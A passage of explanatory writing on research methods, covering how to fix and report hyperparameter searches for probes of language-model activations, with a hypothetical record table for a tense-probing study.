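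They also decided in advance to count a result as a gain only if its 95% interval excluded zero and the average improvement was more than three points. None of the 18 comparisons met this standard. Fixing the standard and the menu in advance prevents a researcher from lowering the standard after seeing a two-point improvement, or from adding settings for only one network. A dated record also lets readers check when the researcher chose the menu, which they can't tell from a selection charge alone.

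"In advance" can mean different things, so Johny and Sankoorikal give their analyses one of four labels. The first is for rules they fixed before seeing any relevant data, and the second is for rules they fixed before the runs in question but after seeing related results. The other two are for analyses they chose because of the data and for descriptions that had no rule. The 30-setting search has the second label. They had already seen the results of the fixed recipe and of a smaller 16-setting search, and they chose after the fact which network output the probes read.

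A fixed rule can still be a poor one. An earlier criterion in the same study counted a difference as consistent if it averaged more than three points and had the same sign in at least four of five patient groupings or seeds. This rule could give false positives up to 35% of the time for the noisiest comparisons, so the researchers later treated it only as a description. The protocol also allowed only one expansion of the grid, so they didn't widen it again even though many of the selected probes used the highest learning rate in the grid.

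### A record for one result

Whichever method researchers use, readers need to know how they ran the search. Dodge and colleagues proposed a checklist in 2019 that includes the range of each hyperparameter, the number of trials, the method of choosing settings and the validation score corresponding to each test score. They applied it to 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that none reported every item. While 74% gave at least some of the best settings, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

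A similar record for a probe can fit in a short table. In this hypothetical study, a researcher uses linear probes to test whether training a language model makes a sentence's tense easier to read from its activations. The baseline is the same network with random weights.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Menu | 32 layers × 4 pooling rules × 3 penalties = 384 settings, in a protocol dated before the main search |
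| Trials run | 60 settings drawn at random, one seed each; before that, six trial runs on other sentences, which led to the choice of penalties |
| Data used to select | 500 validation sentences; highest accuracy wins, and ties go to the earlier layer |
| Data behind the final scores | 1,000 test sentences whose verbs appear nowhere else in the data; no test scores seen before selection |
| Treatment of the baseline | Same 60 settings, with the winner chosen separately |
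| Test accuracy at default settings (layer 16, mean pooling, middle penalty) | Trained network 81.0%, baseline 71.5% |
| Test accuracy after tuning | Trained network 86.1%, baseline 75.9% |
| Validation accuracy of the winners | Trained network 88.4%, baseline 77.9% |
| Expected best validation accuracy of ten trials | Trained network 86.9%, baseline 76.8% |

This record shows that tuning added 5.1 points for the trained network and 4.4 for the baseline, so the trained network's lead grew only from 9.5 to 10.2 points. The winners' validation scores are 2.3 and 2.0 points above their test scores, which may reflect selection bias, harder verbs in the test set or both. Going from ten trials to 60 raised the trained network's best validation score by about 1.5 points. A reader who wants to add a selection charge can use 8.6 bits, based on the size of the menu, although the six trial runs mean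 the researcher didn't choose the menu entirely in advance.

The record makes unequal tuning easy to spot. If the researcher had tuned only the trained network's probe and left the baseline at its default settings, the lead would have been 14.6 points instead of 10.2. The record doesn't show how much of the task the probes learned from their labels. To show that, the researcher would have to add a control task and say whether its probes had their own search.
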